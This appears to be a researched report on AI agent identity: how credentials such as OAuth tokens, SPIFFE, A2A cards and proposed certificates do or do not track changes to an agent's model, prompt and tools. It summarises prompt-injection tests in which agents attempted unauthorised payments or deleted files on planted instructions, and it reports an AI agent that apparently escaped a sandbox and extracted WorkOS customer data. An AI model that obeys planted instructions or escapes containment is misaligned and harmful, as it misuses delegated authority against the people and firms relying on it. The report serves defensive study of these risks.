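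The invoice agent's move to a cheaper model could therefore make it more likely to attempt such payments. At these average rates, 100 such emails would lead to about 19 attempted payments with a flagship model and 60 with a cheaper one. The finance director's approval and the token would be the same in both cases. A fallback could have a similar effect by passing a single email to a weaker model, even if nobody had decided to save money.

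The gap between the two averages is large, but the paper gives no paired confidence interval for it, so we can't tell how much of it is due to chance or to the choice of models. Both groups included models with high rates, so paying more does not guarantee a safer agent. The tests counted attempts in a sandbox, an isolated environment where no money could move. A company with a control like ScopeGate could see many more attempts after a swap and still lose no money.

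Results for individual models matter more than the averages to a company choosing a replacement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made no unauthorised attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model from the same family, made them in 98% of trials. The rate was 8.7% for GLM-5.2 and 100% for GLM-4.5-Air. The paper's examples come from the ends of the range, so they are not typical, but they show that a familiar brand name is a poor guide to this risk.

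Test results also depend on how the planted instruction is written. Mistral Large attempted the forbidden action in 2.7% of trials when the instruction was crude and in 45.9% when it fitted the task. A company that tried only crude instructions before swapping models could wrongly conclude that the new one was safe.

An agent's behavior can also vary while its model name stays the same. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested whether agents would delete files because of an instruction planted in their memory. With the same type of prompt and system instructions, GPT-4.1 did so in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the provider's serving system and in 1 of 126 on another. Comparisons between dates were less clear, because Leong had also changed the wording or the test program.

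In Leong's work, the same 14,294 trials gave an average deletion rate of 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which deletion requests counted. A company that compares its old and new models therefore needs to score both by the same rule, and rates published in different papers may not be comparable.

### Genuine messages with unauthorised instructions

Some defences check where a message came from. A company could require a cryptographic signature on every record that enters the agent's memory, and reject any record without a valid one. This works against forgery. In Leong's sandbox, the control stopped all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before they reached a model.

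An agent can be led to misuse its authority when a trusted program signs something a stranger wrote. For example, a company's mail system might sign every incoming email to show that it arrived unaltered. The signature would be valid even if the email contained an instruction that nobody at the company had approved. Leong argues that a signature establishes who vouched for a record, but not whether its contents have any authority.

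Leong tested this with agents running on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a validly signed record containing a request to delete files. When the agent had no deletion token, the control blocked every attempt. When it had a token for one folder, the control blocked all 83 attempts to delete anything elsewhere. But when the record named a target inside the permitted folder, the agent deleted files there in 31 of 42 trials. The control followed its policy correctly, since the policy did not distinguish a deletion the owner wanted from one a stranger had suggested.

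The limit on reply length also affected these results, because the test program had cut off some of Claude's replies before it could finish its requests. Raising the limit made the agent better at its job but also easier to misuse. The three models together completed 144 of 150 legitimate deletions, up from 120, and 36 of the 42 unwanted ones, up from 31.

ScopeGate has the same limit. Suppose an approved supplier sends a genuine email billing the company 4,900 euros for goods it never delivered. The account is on the list and the amount is below the ceiling, so the payment goes through. The company could require a matching purchase order and a delivery record, both from systems that the agent can't edit. Each requirement rules out more improper payments, but someone has to think of it in advance and keep the records accurate. Stopping the remaining improper payments still depends on the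 model's judgement, which can change when the model is swapped.

### Incidents at Meta and WorkOS

In 2026 outsiders took over other people's Instagram accounts by using an AI-assisted support tool that had Meta's authority to help users recover their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general says the company discovered the problem on 31 May. The Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and gives 17 April as the starting date, so the misuse went on for about six weeks.

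Meta based its count on password resets made through the tool and called the figure an upper bound, according to the notice quoted in techyes' *Meta ai support chatbot exploit instagram accounts* (2026). Meta's records showed which accounts the tool had reset, but not exactly how many were hijacked.

In its filing, Meta blamed a separate piece of code that failed to verify email addresses and said the AI tool worked as intended, according to The Executive Brief's *Meta says a bug in its AI chatbot helped hijack 20,225 Instagram*. If Meta is right, a better model would not have fixed the problem, because it would have relied on the same faulty code. Meta disabled the tool and made the affected users reset their passwords, The Decoder reported.

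At WorkOS, which sells software infrastructure to developers, the deputy was an internal sales tool with access to customer records. The tool used that access on behalf of an outsider, an AI agent that, according to a security researcher who came forward, had escaped from a test environment. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) gives the company's timeline. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. On 30 October the agent retrieved records in bulk, and WorkOS noticed the unusual number of database queries, traced them to the sales tool and removed public access to it. WorkOS disclosed the incident on 2 November and on 6 November attributed the access to the AI agent, citing the researcher's account.

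## What current identity standards attach a credential to

WorkOS traced the unusual queries to its own sales tool but relied on an outside researcher's account to identify the agent behind them. Identity standards are meant to let services identify the sender when a request arrives. The main ones attach a credential to a registered application, a running process or a published description, and none requires the credential to name a model.

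Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human identity. Their April 2026 survey drew on about 80 sources and rated how well each standard suits agents. SAML, an older standard behind many companies' single sign-on, failed because it assumes a person is using a browser, while the other standards did better.

### OAuth and the registered application

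Before a program can ask for an OAuth token, its developer usually registers it with the authorisation server, which gives it a client identifier. In the invoice agent's token, this is `invoice-agent`. The identifier refers to this registration, which typically holds the program's name and the web addresses it may use, but not its model or system prompt.

The Dynamic Client Registration Protocol, an optional extension from 2015, has a field for the software's version and recommends changing the value with every update. The company could use this field to record a change of model. But the protocol doesn't specify whether a new model counts as an update, and the payment service may never receive the version, because it is stored in the registration and not necessarily in the token.

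The token doesn't specify the agent's tools either. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth has no way to match a token's scopes, the permissions it lists, to an agent's skills. If a developer gave the invoice agent a new tool for issuing refunds through the same payment service, the tool could use the existing token for any refund within the token's limits.

South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) describe OAuth's consent process as the main way individuals delegate authority to agents they use with their own email or bank accounts. OAuth doesn't require the application to ask the user again when its developer changes the model, so a person may have consented to an agent that behaved quite differently from the current one.

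### SPIFFE and the running process

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, identifies a workload, or running process. For example, an invoice agent might have the name `spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent`. Before issuing a credential for that name, a program such as SPIRE checks properties of the process requesting it. The credentials are short-lived, and SPIRE renews them automatically.

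Whether SPIRE detects a change to the agent depends on which properties the operator chooses to check. Suppose the operator packages the agent's code and system prompt in a container image, a bundle of files from which a machine starts the program. If SPIRE checks for that exact image, editing the prompt produces a different image, and the agent gets no new credential until the operator configures SPIRE to accept it. The agent can still get new credentials after the edit if SPIRE checks only which user account the process runs under.

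Neither check covers a rented model, which runs on the provider's servers. SPIRE could detect that the company had changed the model name in the agent's settings, if those settings were in the image, but it would not detect that the provider had pointed an alias at a new version.

Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as the most mature option for authentication. They note that thousands of copies of one agent may run at once and that workload identities can distinguish them. This could help an investigator match a payment to a particular process and then look up how the company had configured that process. But a SPIFFE credential carries no permissions of its own.

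### MCP connections and A2A Agent Cards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed for AI applications, but it adds little to OAuth on this point. It uses OAuth for permissions and, as Otsuka and colleagues note, deliberately leaves identity out of scope. The tool's server can check that a token is valid and covers the request, but not which model made the request.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced, lets agents find and work with one another. Each agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent's skills and how to connect to it. A supplier's ordering agent could read the invoice agent's card to learn that the invoice agent accepts invoices and answers questions about payment.

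The card has a field for the agent's version, but the publisher decides what counts as a new version. It has no standard field for the model. The publisher can sign the card, which protects it from alteration but doesn't show that it matches the agent now running. A company could replace the invoice agent's model and leave the same card online for months, still correctly signed.

The last column of the table gives the survey's verdicts. "Available" means ready for production use, and "partial" means the standard has structural gaps.

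| Scheme | What it identifies | Are the model, prompt or tools part of it? | After a swap | Survey verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | A registered application and the permissions someone gave it | No, although a registration can include a software version | The token works until it expires or someone revokes it | Partial |
| SPIFFE | A running process or container | Only if they are inside the software that the operator chose to check | The process keeps its name and receives new credentials if it still passes the checks | Available |
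| MCP authorisation | The application that connects to a tool, through OAuth | No | As for OAuth | Partial |
| A2A Agent Card | An agent's published description | The card lists skills and a version, but has no standard field for the model | The publisher decides whether to issue a new card | Partial |

SPIFFE is rated higher for how well it does what it was designed to do, but it may be no more useful than OAuth for finding out which model paid an invoice.

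### Agent directories

Software companies sell products that build on these standards to keep an inventory of agents. Otsuka and colleagues describe Saviynt's platform, which manages the accounts of people and machines together, and RadiantOne, which connects records from separate identity systems so that agents aren't left on forgotten lists. These products help a company decide who may register an agent, which policy applies to it and when to retire it.

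An inventory would be a sensible place to record the approved model and prompt, but these products rely on each agent already having a trustworthy identity. If the company recorded "Opus 5.5" in the invoice agent's entry and the agent fell back to Opus 4.8, the entry would be wrong until someone corrected it.

Other products issue the credentials themselves. Version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores and hands out passwords and keys, added support for SPIFFE. Vouched sells a "Know Your Agent" service modelled on the identity checks banks run on customers. Otsuka and colleagues found that products in this group use incompatible credential formats and delegation rules. South and colleagues had warned against such fragmentation in October 2025. If one vendor added the model to its credentials, a service using another vendor's system might not be able to read it.

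### NIST's work in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to find out how far existing standards can be applied to AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes a possible project and asks for public comment. It asks which details an agent's identity must include, whether those details should be fixed or change with each task, and whether the identity should depend on particular hardware or software.

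The paper also asks whether permissions can adjust when an agent's circumstances change, such as when it gains access to new tools. It doesn't ask about a new model or a rewritten prompt, although a respondent could have raised either under the question on identity details.

Some of the standards that Booth and colleagues list could be used to notify other systems when an agent's model is replaced. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management lets an organisation create, update and revoke identities across many systems, and Next Generation Access Control can change access rules in response to events. The company could combine them so that when its own staff replaced the invoice agent's model, the payment service suspended the agent until someone had reviewed it. Neither standard detects changes, though, so this arrangement would miss a change that the provider made without telling anyone.

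The project would cover agents inside companies, where the operator controls both the agent and many of the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The project would include the invoice agent but not the agent that reached WorkOS's customer records.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses. In response to a separate NIST request about agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body for identity standards, described a mismatch between what people expect of identity systems and what organisations have put in place. Agents need detailed access decisions from infrastructure that is still maturing.

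NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, published on 27 August, draws on the responses to the concept paper. It argues that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents, such as sharing passwords and issuing keys that last for years. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, and points out that a bearer token or a fixed API key doesn't prove identity.

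One remedy in the post is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an addition to OAuth that ties a token to a private key. The program has to prove with each request that it has the key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But this wouldn't reveal a change of model, because the code around the invoice agent's model would hold the key and keep using it with the new model.

The post's warning about human approval applies more directly to changes to the model and prompt. People who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them, and NIST notes that this has already happened with login confirmations. If the finance director had to approve every corrected typo in the system prompt, they might also approve an important change without reading it.

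NIST's post doesn't discuss changes to an agent's model, prompt or tools under the same credentials, but some readers raised them in the comments. "The agent changes tools mid-run. The key is still the same," wrote one. Another thought most of the remaining practical work was in getting from authorising an agent at the start to knowing that it is still authorised as its work changes. These are individual opinions, but better token protection won't solve the problem they describe.

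NIST also worked on that protection, finalising guidelines on 15 September to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers (NIST, 2026). On 27 October Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in the series, with Bill Fisher, Ryan Galluzzo and Tom Clancy. For the main product, NIST intends to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide, but the programme for a talk by Galluzzo on 10 November still listed the project as "planned".

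### Software and its running copies at IETF 127

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth, discussed agents in several sessions at its 127th meeting in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the OAuth group and WIMSE, a group that works on identities for workloads across different systems. Participants discussed an old ambiguity in OAuth's client identifiers, which people have used for both a piece of software and a single running copy of it.

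This ambiguity matters when a company introduces a new model gradually. Suppose it runs ten copies of the invoice agent and moves one of them to a cheaper model as a trial. If all ten use the identifier `invoice-agent`, the payment service can't identify which copy sent a duplicate payment. Giving each copy its own identifier would narrow the search to one process. That identifier wouldn't show which model the process was using, so the company would still need its own records to find out.

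Agents can also start other agents to do part of a task. Flanagan says that what a service needs to know about these helpers depends on its purpose. Someone deciding who is liable for a mistake needs to know who was involved and what authority they had, while a website that wants to serve agents more efficiently may only need to know that it is dealing with an agent. Flanagan adds that knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it.

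Another session, on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to explore a topic before deciding whether to form a working group. A standard from such a group would probably be years away.

Individual engineers have been quicker to write proposals. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed one of these, a draft called AIMS, which combines existing standards into a design for managing agents' identities. It covers an agent's whole life cycle, so a rule about replaced models would fit naturally in it. In April 2026 its security sections were still marked "to do", and it was an individual submission to the WIMSE group, so it did not have the group's endorsement.

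### The Singapore Consensus

Outside the standards bodies, AI researchers and companies have agreed that agents should be traceable. Singapore's government brought them together in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and several government safety institutes. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing risk. The first is to give agents the least privilege they need, the second is "traceable identity", and the third is to keep their actions auditable.

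The principle carries some weight because the contributors who accepted it include competing companies. But the consensus is a scientific document and isn't binding. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their principles rest on much better evidence than others. They list infrastructure for identifying and authenticating agents among the research priorities, so they don't regard the existing schemes as sufficient.

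They divide responsibility among developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud companies and open-source projects, and conclude that none of these groups can make agents trustworthy alone. In the case of the invoice agent, only the provider is certain to know that the model behind an alias has changed, while the company is the one that can have the agent checked again and its credential reissued. A rule that credentials must be updated when the model changes would therefore need the provider to announce significant changes and the company to act on them.

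Providers already announce many changes in their changelogs, but neither OAuth nor SPIFFE connects these notices to a token. A provider would also have to decide which changes were significant, including changes to the systems around a model, even when the model's ID stays the same.

### Whether to extend the standards or replace them

People who work on agent identity disagree about how much of the existing identity infrastructure to keep. Kalyanasundaram (2026), who works at the identity software company WSO2, argues for extending current standards instead of building special infrastructure for agents, because the identity community has spent twenty years strengthening those standards and companies have already installed them. NIST takes much the same view.

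Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents need identity infrastructure designed from first principles. They define AI identity as a continuous relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what people observe it doing, and the degree of confidence that the two match. A single identity check can't establish that relationship, partly because the operator may change the agent's configuration between registering it and using it.

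Their survey identifies five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes:

- checking that an action matches what the person intended
- keeping someone accountable when agents delegate to other agents
- maintaining the integrity of an agent's identity
- making governance visible and enforceable
- keeping identity systems workable over time

A swap mainly concerns the integrity of the agent's identity, but it also affects the other gaps. For instance, a new model may interpret the finance director's instructions differently. Many developers publish a model card that covers a model's training data, intended use and test results, but the card doesn't prove that the model now answering requests is the one it describes.

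Otsuka and colleagues say that engineering effort alone will not close these gaps. Their claim is persuasive for intention, since no credential can show that an agent has understood its task, but less so for recording which model and prompt an agent has. OAuth tokens can carry extra fields, and SPIRE can already refuse a credential to altered software. Engineers could build on both without a new theory of identity, for example by issuing certificates that depend on an agent's configuration. This would be harder for a model that runs on someone else's servers.

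### The privacy objection

A credential that described an agent in more detail would help investigators, but it could also reveal private information about the person using the agent. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of websites visited would show that the person had looked at several airlines, while a detailed record of the agent's instructions could reveal the medical condition, the budget and the job search.

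Flanagan is most concerned about identifiers that let different services link one person's activities. Websites and data brokers already link people's browsing this way, and engineers have spent years trying to limit it. Labeling a program as an agent doesn't have to reveal its user, but the information that services exchange to trust it might.

Configuration details would make this worse for personal agents. A hash of a system prompt is the same wherever the agent presents it. If someone wrote their own prompt, its hash might be unique to them. A pharmacy and an airline could then compare records and find that they had dealt with the same person, without reading the prompt.

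This conflicts directly with NIST's recommendation to tie an agent's credentials to the user or system behind it. NIST's reason is accountability. If a person gives an agent their password, a shop may be unable to tell which of them placed an order. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is in the early stages of looking at agent credentials that would be tied to users.

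The objection is weaker for the invoice agent, because suppliers already know which company is paying them and the agent has no privacy of its own to protect. The company might still not want to tell every supplier which model it uses, because a fraudster who knew the model could plant instructions that had worked on it before.

Flanagan observes that a service can establish an agent's authority to act without learning who gave it. Similarly, the company's authorisation server could confirm to the payment service that someone had approved the agent's current configuration, and keep the model name and prompt only in its own records. Giving each service a different identifier for the agent would make it harder for services to link their records of what it did. The authorisation server could still link everything, which is acceptable when a company runs the server for its own agent but less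 so when an outside firm runs it for millions of people.

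## Tying a credential to the agent's configuration

An authorisation server must be able to recognise the agent's current configuration to confirm that someone approved it. Computer scientists worked out how to do this for ordinary programs more than thirty years ago, and several recent designs adapt their method to agents.

### Programs as principals

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) treats a program as a principal in its own right. An access list can then allow requests from a particular program on a particular machine, and refuse requests from that machine when it runs something else. A program's full text would identify it exactly but is far too long to put in a list, so the paper uses the program's digest, or cryptographic hash.

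People can't read digests, and every new version of a program has a different one. Lampson and colleagues solved both problems with a signed certificate stating that a digest "speaks for" a program's name. The access list contains only the name, so it stays the same when developers release a new version. Someone with authority over the name signs a certificate for the new digest.

For example, the payment service's list could name `invoice-agent`, and the company could sign a certificate for one combination of code, system prompt and tools. Editing the prompt would then require a new certificate.

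Whoever signed it would be judging that the edited agent was still the same agent. Lampson and colleagues counted two versions as the same program if both obeyed the same specification. Nobody has a complete specification of how a language model should handle invoices, so the company would have to rely on tests.

The scheme also depends on the machine that computes the digest, because the service has to trust that machine to correctly identify the program sending the request. That trust is reasonable for the company's own server, but a rented model runs on the provider's machines.

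### Keys that hardware holds back

Someone who had tampered with a machine's operating system could make it report a false digest. Lampson and colleagues therefore wanted hardware that would make the machine's private key readable at restart, then hide it until the next restart. Without this protection, one operating system could impersonate another.

Many modern computers have a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that does something similar. As the computer starts up, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and the chip combines the hashes in a set of registers. The owner can seal a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, so that the chip releases it only when the registers hold particular values.

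But ordinary maintenance changes the values. According to the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, adding a disk partition alters one register and updating the firmware's certificates alters another. In January 2024 a user wrote on ArchWiki's *Talk:Systemd cryptenroll* that a firmware update had left them unable to unlock their laptop's disk. They hadn't kept a copy of the recovery key and had to reinstall the system.

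To avoid this, administrators had to re-enrol every sealed secret before each operating system update and remove the old enrolment afterwards. Poettering (2022), in *Brave New Trusted Boot World*, also criticised the lack of a cryptographic way to revoke an old version's secrets. An attacker who could exploit the old version could still reach those secrets after the owner had updated.

A signed policy makes updates easier. Planas (2026), in *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption*, describes how openSUSE, a version of Linux, uses one. At start-up, the computer reads a file containing the expected register values and a signature. The chip releases the disk password if the signature is valid and the values match. After an update, the system needs a new signed file, but the password does not have to be sealed again.

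An operator could protect the invoice agent's key in the same way, with a signed policy for each approved configuration. The operator would also need to withdraw old policies. Otherwise, if the company replaced a model because it paid fraudulent invoices, anyone who could restore the old configuration might also restore its access to the key.

### Apple's designated requirement

Apple lets programs keep their access through updates without a new approval each time. According to Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature*, a signed Mac program includes hashes of its parts, which reveal any alteration, and a designated requirement, which is a rule for deciding whether two pieces of code count as the same program. The rule for Apple Mail might be that Apple signed the program and that its identifier is `com.apple.Mail`. A new version that meets this rule still counts as Mail, even if its code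 is completely different.

The keychain, where Macs store passwords, relies on this rule to let a program that saved a password read it back after an update. If the program fails its own requirement, the user sees a permission prompt every time, even after choosing "Always Allow", according to the developer post *Explicit Requirement Satisfied*. In a 2009 talk transcribed by Nonstrict, the Apple architect who invented code signing, known as Perry the Cynic, said that recognising code this way had "solved the software update problem".

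A similar rule for the invoice agent might require the company's signature and the identifier `invoice-agent`. It would keep out impostors but accept every change the company signed, including Monday's switch to a cheaper model. Meeting the rule shows who published the program but gives little evidence of how the new version behaves.

Apple limits the risk by treating some permissions separately. A program in its App Sandbox can use the camera only if the program's signature includes an entitlement for it, so a new version that needs the camera has to declare it. But Apple makes most of these decisions at a single point, and warns that code injected into a running program can avoid the check made at launch. Agents have a similar weakness, because an email or a stored note can change their behaviour after they start.

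### Zhou's capability-bound certificate

In March 2026 Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposed a certificate that stops working when an agent's tools change. Zhou calls it "capability-bound", using "capability" for the agent's model and tools and not in Hardy's sense of an unforgeable reference. It extends X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use. A simplified version for the invoice agent might look like this, with invented hashes:

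```
agent:       invoice-agent, and its public key
issuer:      the company
model:       provider; model name; model version
tools:       inbox-reader     2.1   7b1e...   read inbox
             payment-drafter  1.4   c09a...   draft payments
             payment-sender   3.0   52fd...   send payments
limits:      access tier; delegation depth;
             allowed models; request rate
repeatable:  how closely a rerun should match
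valid:       start and end dates
signature:   the issuer's
```

Each tool has a name, a version, a hash and a set of permissions. For an open-source tool, the hash covers the source code. Software puts the list into a standard form, so that the same tools always give the same result, and hashes the whole list. Zhou's access rule then compares two hashes:

```
hash(tools the agent has now) = hash(tools in the certificate)
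```

If they differ, the agent gets no access. Zhou deliberately leaves conversation and memory out of the hash because they change constantly, and a certificate that covered memory would fail whenever the agent took a note. According to Zhou, conversation and memory affect which action the agent chooses, while tools determine which actions are possible and rarely change.

Suppose the company adds a refund tool on Wednesday and forgets to issue a new certificate. The agent then tries to pay an ordinary bill of 1,940 euros from supplier 112. The payment service, or a proxy in front of it, runs Zhou's four phases in order.

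| Phase | What the service checks | Result on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Chain integrity | The signatures lead back to a trusted issuer, and no certificate has wider limits than the one above it | Pass |
| Capability binding | The current tool list has the certified hash | Fail, because the list has four tools |
| Trust constraints | The certificate's access tier is high enough for this request | Not reached |
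| Revocation | The issuer has not withdrawn the certificate | Not reached |

The service refuses the payment, even though the payment has nothing to do with refunds. The company can remove the new tool, or have a responsible person approve it and issue another certificate. The OAuth token would have allowed both the payment and any refund within the token's limits.

### Speed and test results

The basic check takes about 97 microseconds (roughly 0.1 milliseconds), and hashing a list of ten tools adds about five microseconds. Zhou measured these times on an Apple M2 computer and says a typical tool call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, so the delay would be hard to notice.

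The basic check requires the service to see the whole tool list. Zhou also offers selective disclosure, a cryptographic method that lets the agent prove some facts about its certificate while hiding the rest. The invoice agent could prove to a supplier that its certificate names a model from an approved set without revealing which one. This would answer part of the privacy objection to detailed credentials. Checking such a proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as the basic check, and creating it takes another 14.7 milliseconds. Together, the two steps would lengthen a 50-millisecond call by more than half.

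Zhou tested a prototype with real calls to Claude models and seven staged attacks, such as adding a tool, altering a tool's code and swapping the model. The prototype caught all seven and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ordinary OAuth, which lacks the certificate's checks, caught none of the attacks. But the design was meant to stop these attacks, so the results give little idea of how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it.

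### What the certificate misses

The certificate has no field for the system prompt, so someone could delete the invoice agent's rule about matching purchase orders without changing the tool hash. Such a certificate would not have detected the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 either. The omission is surprising, because a system prompt changes much less often than a conversation and the operator could easily hash it.

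Zhou defines the requirement as covering both the model and the tools, but the hash covers only the tools. The model's name and version are in a separate field, and none of the four phases compares them with the model in use. Zhou's prototype does compare the names, and it caught an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 under a certificate for Claude Sonnet 4. But the model field is only a declaration, so to check whether the named model produced an answer, Zhou relies on rerunning it or on hardware evidence, which the next section covers.

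Closed tools have a similar problem. The company can't hash code it can't see, so it hashes the tool's public description instead (its name, version, and input and output formats). A supplier could rewrite the code without changing that description, and the certificate would stay the same. Zhou acknowledges this and suggests that rerunning the agent might reveal a change in behaviour.

Some tools are so general that you can tell little about what an agent can do from seeing them on a list. If the invoice agent had a tool for running code, it could write a program to issue refunds without adding anything to its tool list. Zhou recommends confining such tools to a restricted environment or monitoring them as they run.

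The comparison also needs an accurate list of the agent's current tools. In the selective-disclosure version, the agent's own software computes the current hash, so altered software could submit the old list. Routing every tool call through a separate proxy would help, because the proxy could refuse any tool missing from the certificate. Zhou built a small proxy in Python, and it caught five staged attacks, including an added tool and an altered one.

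Frequent updates create pressure to loosen the rule. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls the overhead negligible because each operation takes less than 100 microseconds. That estimate covers only computer time. Having a person review every update would mean about two reviews per working day, and NIST has warned that people approve requests without reading them when they get too many.

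Zhou's remedies are certificates that renew automatically and entries that accept a range of versions, such as `web_search@^2.0`. Under the usual meaning of that notation, `postmark-mcp@^1.0` would accept version 1.0.16, the release that secretly copied customers' emails to an outside address. A hash of the exact code would have caught the change. The convenience therefore weakens the protection that distinguishes this certificate from an ordinary one.

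### BAID and the program's code

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, BAID, that makes an agent's program part of its identifier. The identifier combines a hash-like commitment to the program's code, a hash of its configuration profile, the user's identifier and a readable name. The user registers it on a blockchain, a shared public record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

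BAID goes further than comparing hashes by having the agent's software produce a zero-knowledge proof for each step, which lets others check that the registered program ran correctly without seeing its private data. Each proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can drop or reorder a step. The system checks the user's face before the agent starts work, to tie the agent's actions to a person who can answer for them.

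The proofs are slow to generate. On an Apple M1 computer, the face check took 15 seconds to prove, the configuration check took 31, and each exchange with the model took 38 to 40. An invoice that needed three exchanges would take nearly two minutes of proving, and a thousand such invoices would take about 32 hours on that machine. Checking a proof took at most 93 milliseconds, so the agent's operator does most of the computing.

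Zhou objects that an agent can discover new tools while its program stays the same, which would leave BAID's code commitment unchanged. Zhou is right about the code, but BAID also hashes the profile. If the operator listed the permitted tools in the profile, adding one would change that hash. If the profile also included the system prompt, editing the prompt would change the hash too.

A bigger gap is that BAID does not prove which version of the model replied. Zhou describes BAID as proving a language model's entire calculation in about 120 seconds, but Lin and colleagues' design calls a remote model and proves only the program around it. BAID can show that the model's reply came from a particular company's server. If that company moved an alias to a new version of the model, the proof would still be valid because the reply would still come from the same server.

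### Agent Authenticator and the hardware

Other designers are more concerned with theft. In one 2025 attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites this attack and proposes giving agents something like passkeys, the login keys that stay inside a person's phone or laptop. A separate program would hold the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The model could request an action but would never have access to a key.

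A person would sign a mandate listing the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. If the invoice agent's mandate covered only payments, the authenticator would refuse a refund whichever tool requested it. Zhou's certificate also solves Wednesday's problem, but the mandate would let ordinary payments continue.

The hardware affects how closely a key depends on the agent's software. In the strongest form, for agents in the cloud, the hardware releases keys only if the software environment it measures matches an approved one. On a developer's laptop, the chip can prevent a key from being copied but usually can't identify the program using it. Since Ganesan's mandate doesn't name a model, replacing a rented model would affect neither the key nor the mandate. Ganesan has not built a full version of the design, so its performance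 and security are untested.

The table compares how the three designs would handle the same changes to the invoice agent.

| Design | Adding a refund tool | Editing the system prompt | The provider moves an alias | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's certificate | All access stops | No effect | No effect if the declared name and version stay the same | Working prototype |
| BAID | Proofs fail if the change alters the registered code or profile | Proofs fail if the prompt is in the registered code or profile | No effect | Working prototype |
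| Agent Authenticator, in the cloud | Refunds fail unless the mandate allows them; all access stops if the change alters the measured software | Access stops if the prompt is in the measured software | No effect | Design only |

### Whether identity should survive a change

Designers of these systems disagree about whether a credential should survive changes to the agent. Zhou would void it after any change to the model or tools and require a person or organisation to authorise the agent again. The main reason is that existing systems assess an agent only once, when they grant permission. In Zhou's example, a coding agent approved to write and test software adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. All its credentials remain valid, although nobody has considered what it might do with web access. Voiding them would force someone to review the change. A draft standard that Ganesan describes,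 called PTV, also ties identity closely to configuration, using hardware evidence of an agent's model and policy.

*Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), which the digital identity software company SpruceID sent to NIST in April, argues for giving each agent a lasting identity, tied to its owner and operating environment, and permissions that last for a single task or session. Auditors could follow one agent over time, and other organisations could learn to trust it, even as its permissions changed. SpruceID also objects to making a person approve a new OAuth connection for each interaction, because the delay would make agents less useful. People would still decide on requests for extra permissions, or authorise another agent to decide for them.

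Both arguments have force, and the two positions are closer than they seem. Zhou's certificate has a separate field for the agent's identifier, so a company could issue a replacement certificate under the same identifier and keep a continuous history. SpruceID wants the lasting identity to reflect the agent's hardware and software, but it doesn't specify whether new software ends that identity, and it doesn't mention the model. BAID makes continuity harder because its identifier includes the code.

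Lampson and colleagues' scheme already allowed both aims. The invoice agent could keep one name for its history, while its permission to pay depended on a certificate for its current digest. An investigator could then find every payment by `invoice-agent` and see which approved configuration the agent used for each one.

Short-lived permissions alone do not provide this protection, because an agent can refresh its token after a change unless the authorisation server checks the configuration first. Zhou's certificates have the same weakness if they renew automatically without a check. A stricter server could compare the configuration at every renewal, but it would need a rule for which differences matter.

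## Checking which model actually answered

A certificate can list the model the invoice agent uses, but the company can't look inside the provider's servers to confirm it. The model name in each reply isn't proof, because a dishonest provider could put any name there.

Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. With a suitable system prompt, every substitute Tian tried claimed to be the model it had replaced.

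Resellers have a motive to substitute cheaper models, especially in long conversations, because the customer's software resends the whole history with each request. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching to a cheaper model after the fourth turn would have saved a reseller 52–61% of the bill. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models. In that study, about 45.8% of the services failed an identity test, and one that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. These results don't show how often official providers substitute models.

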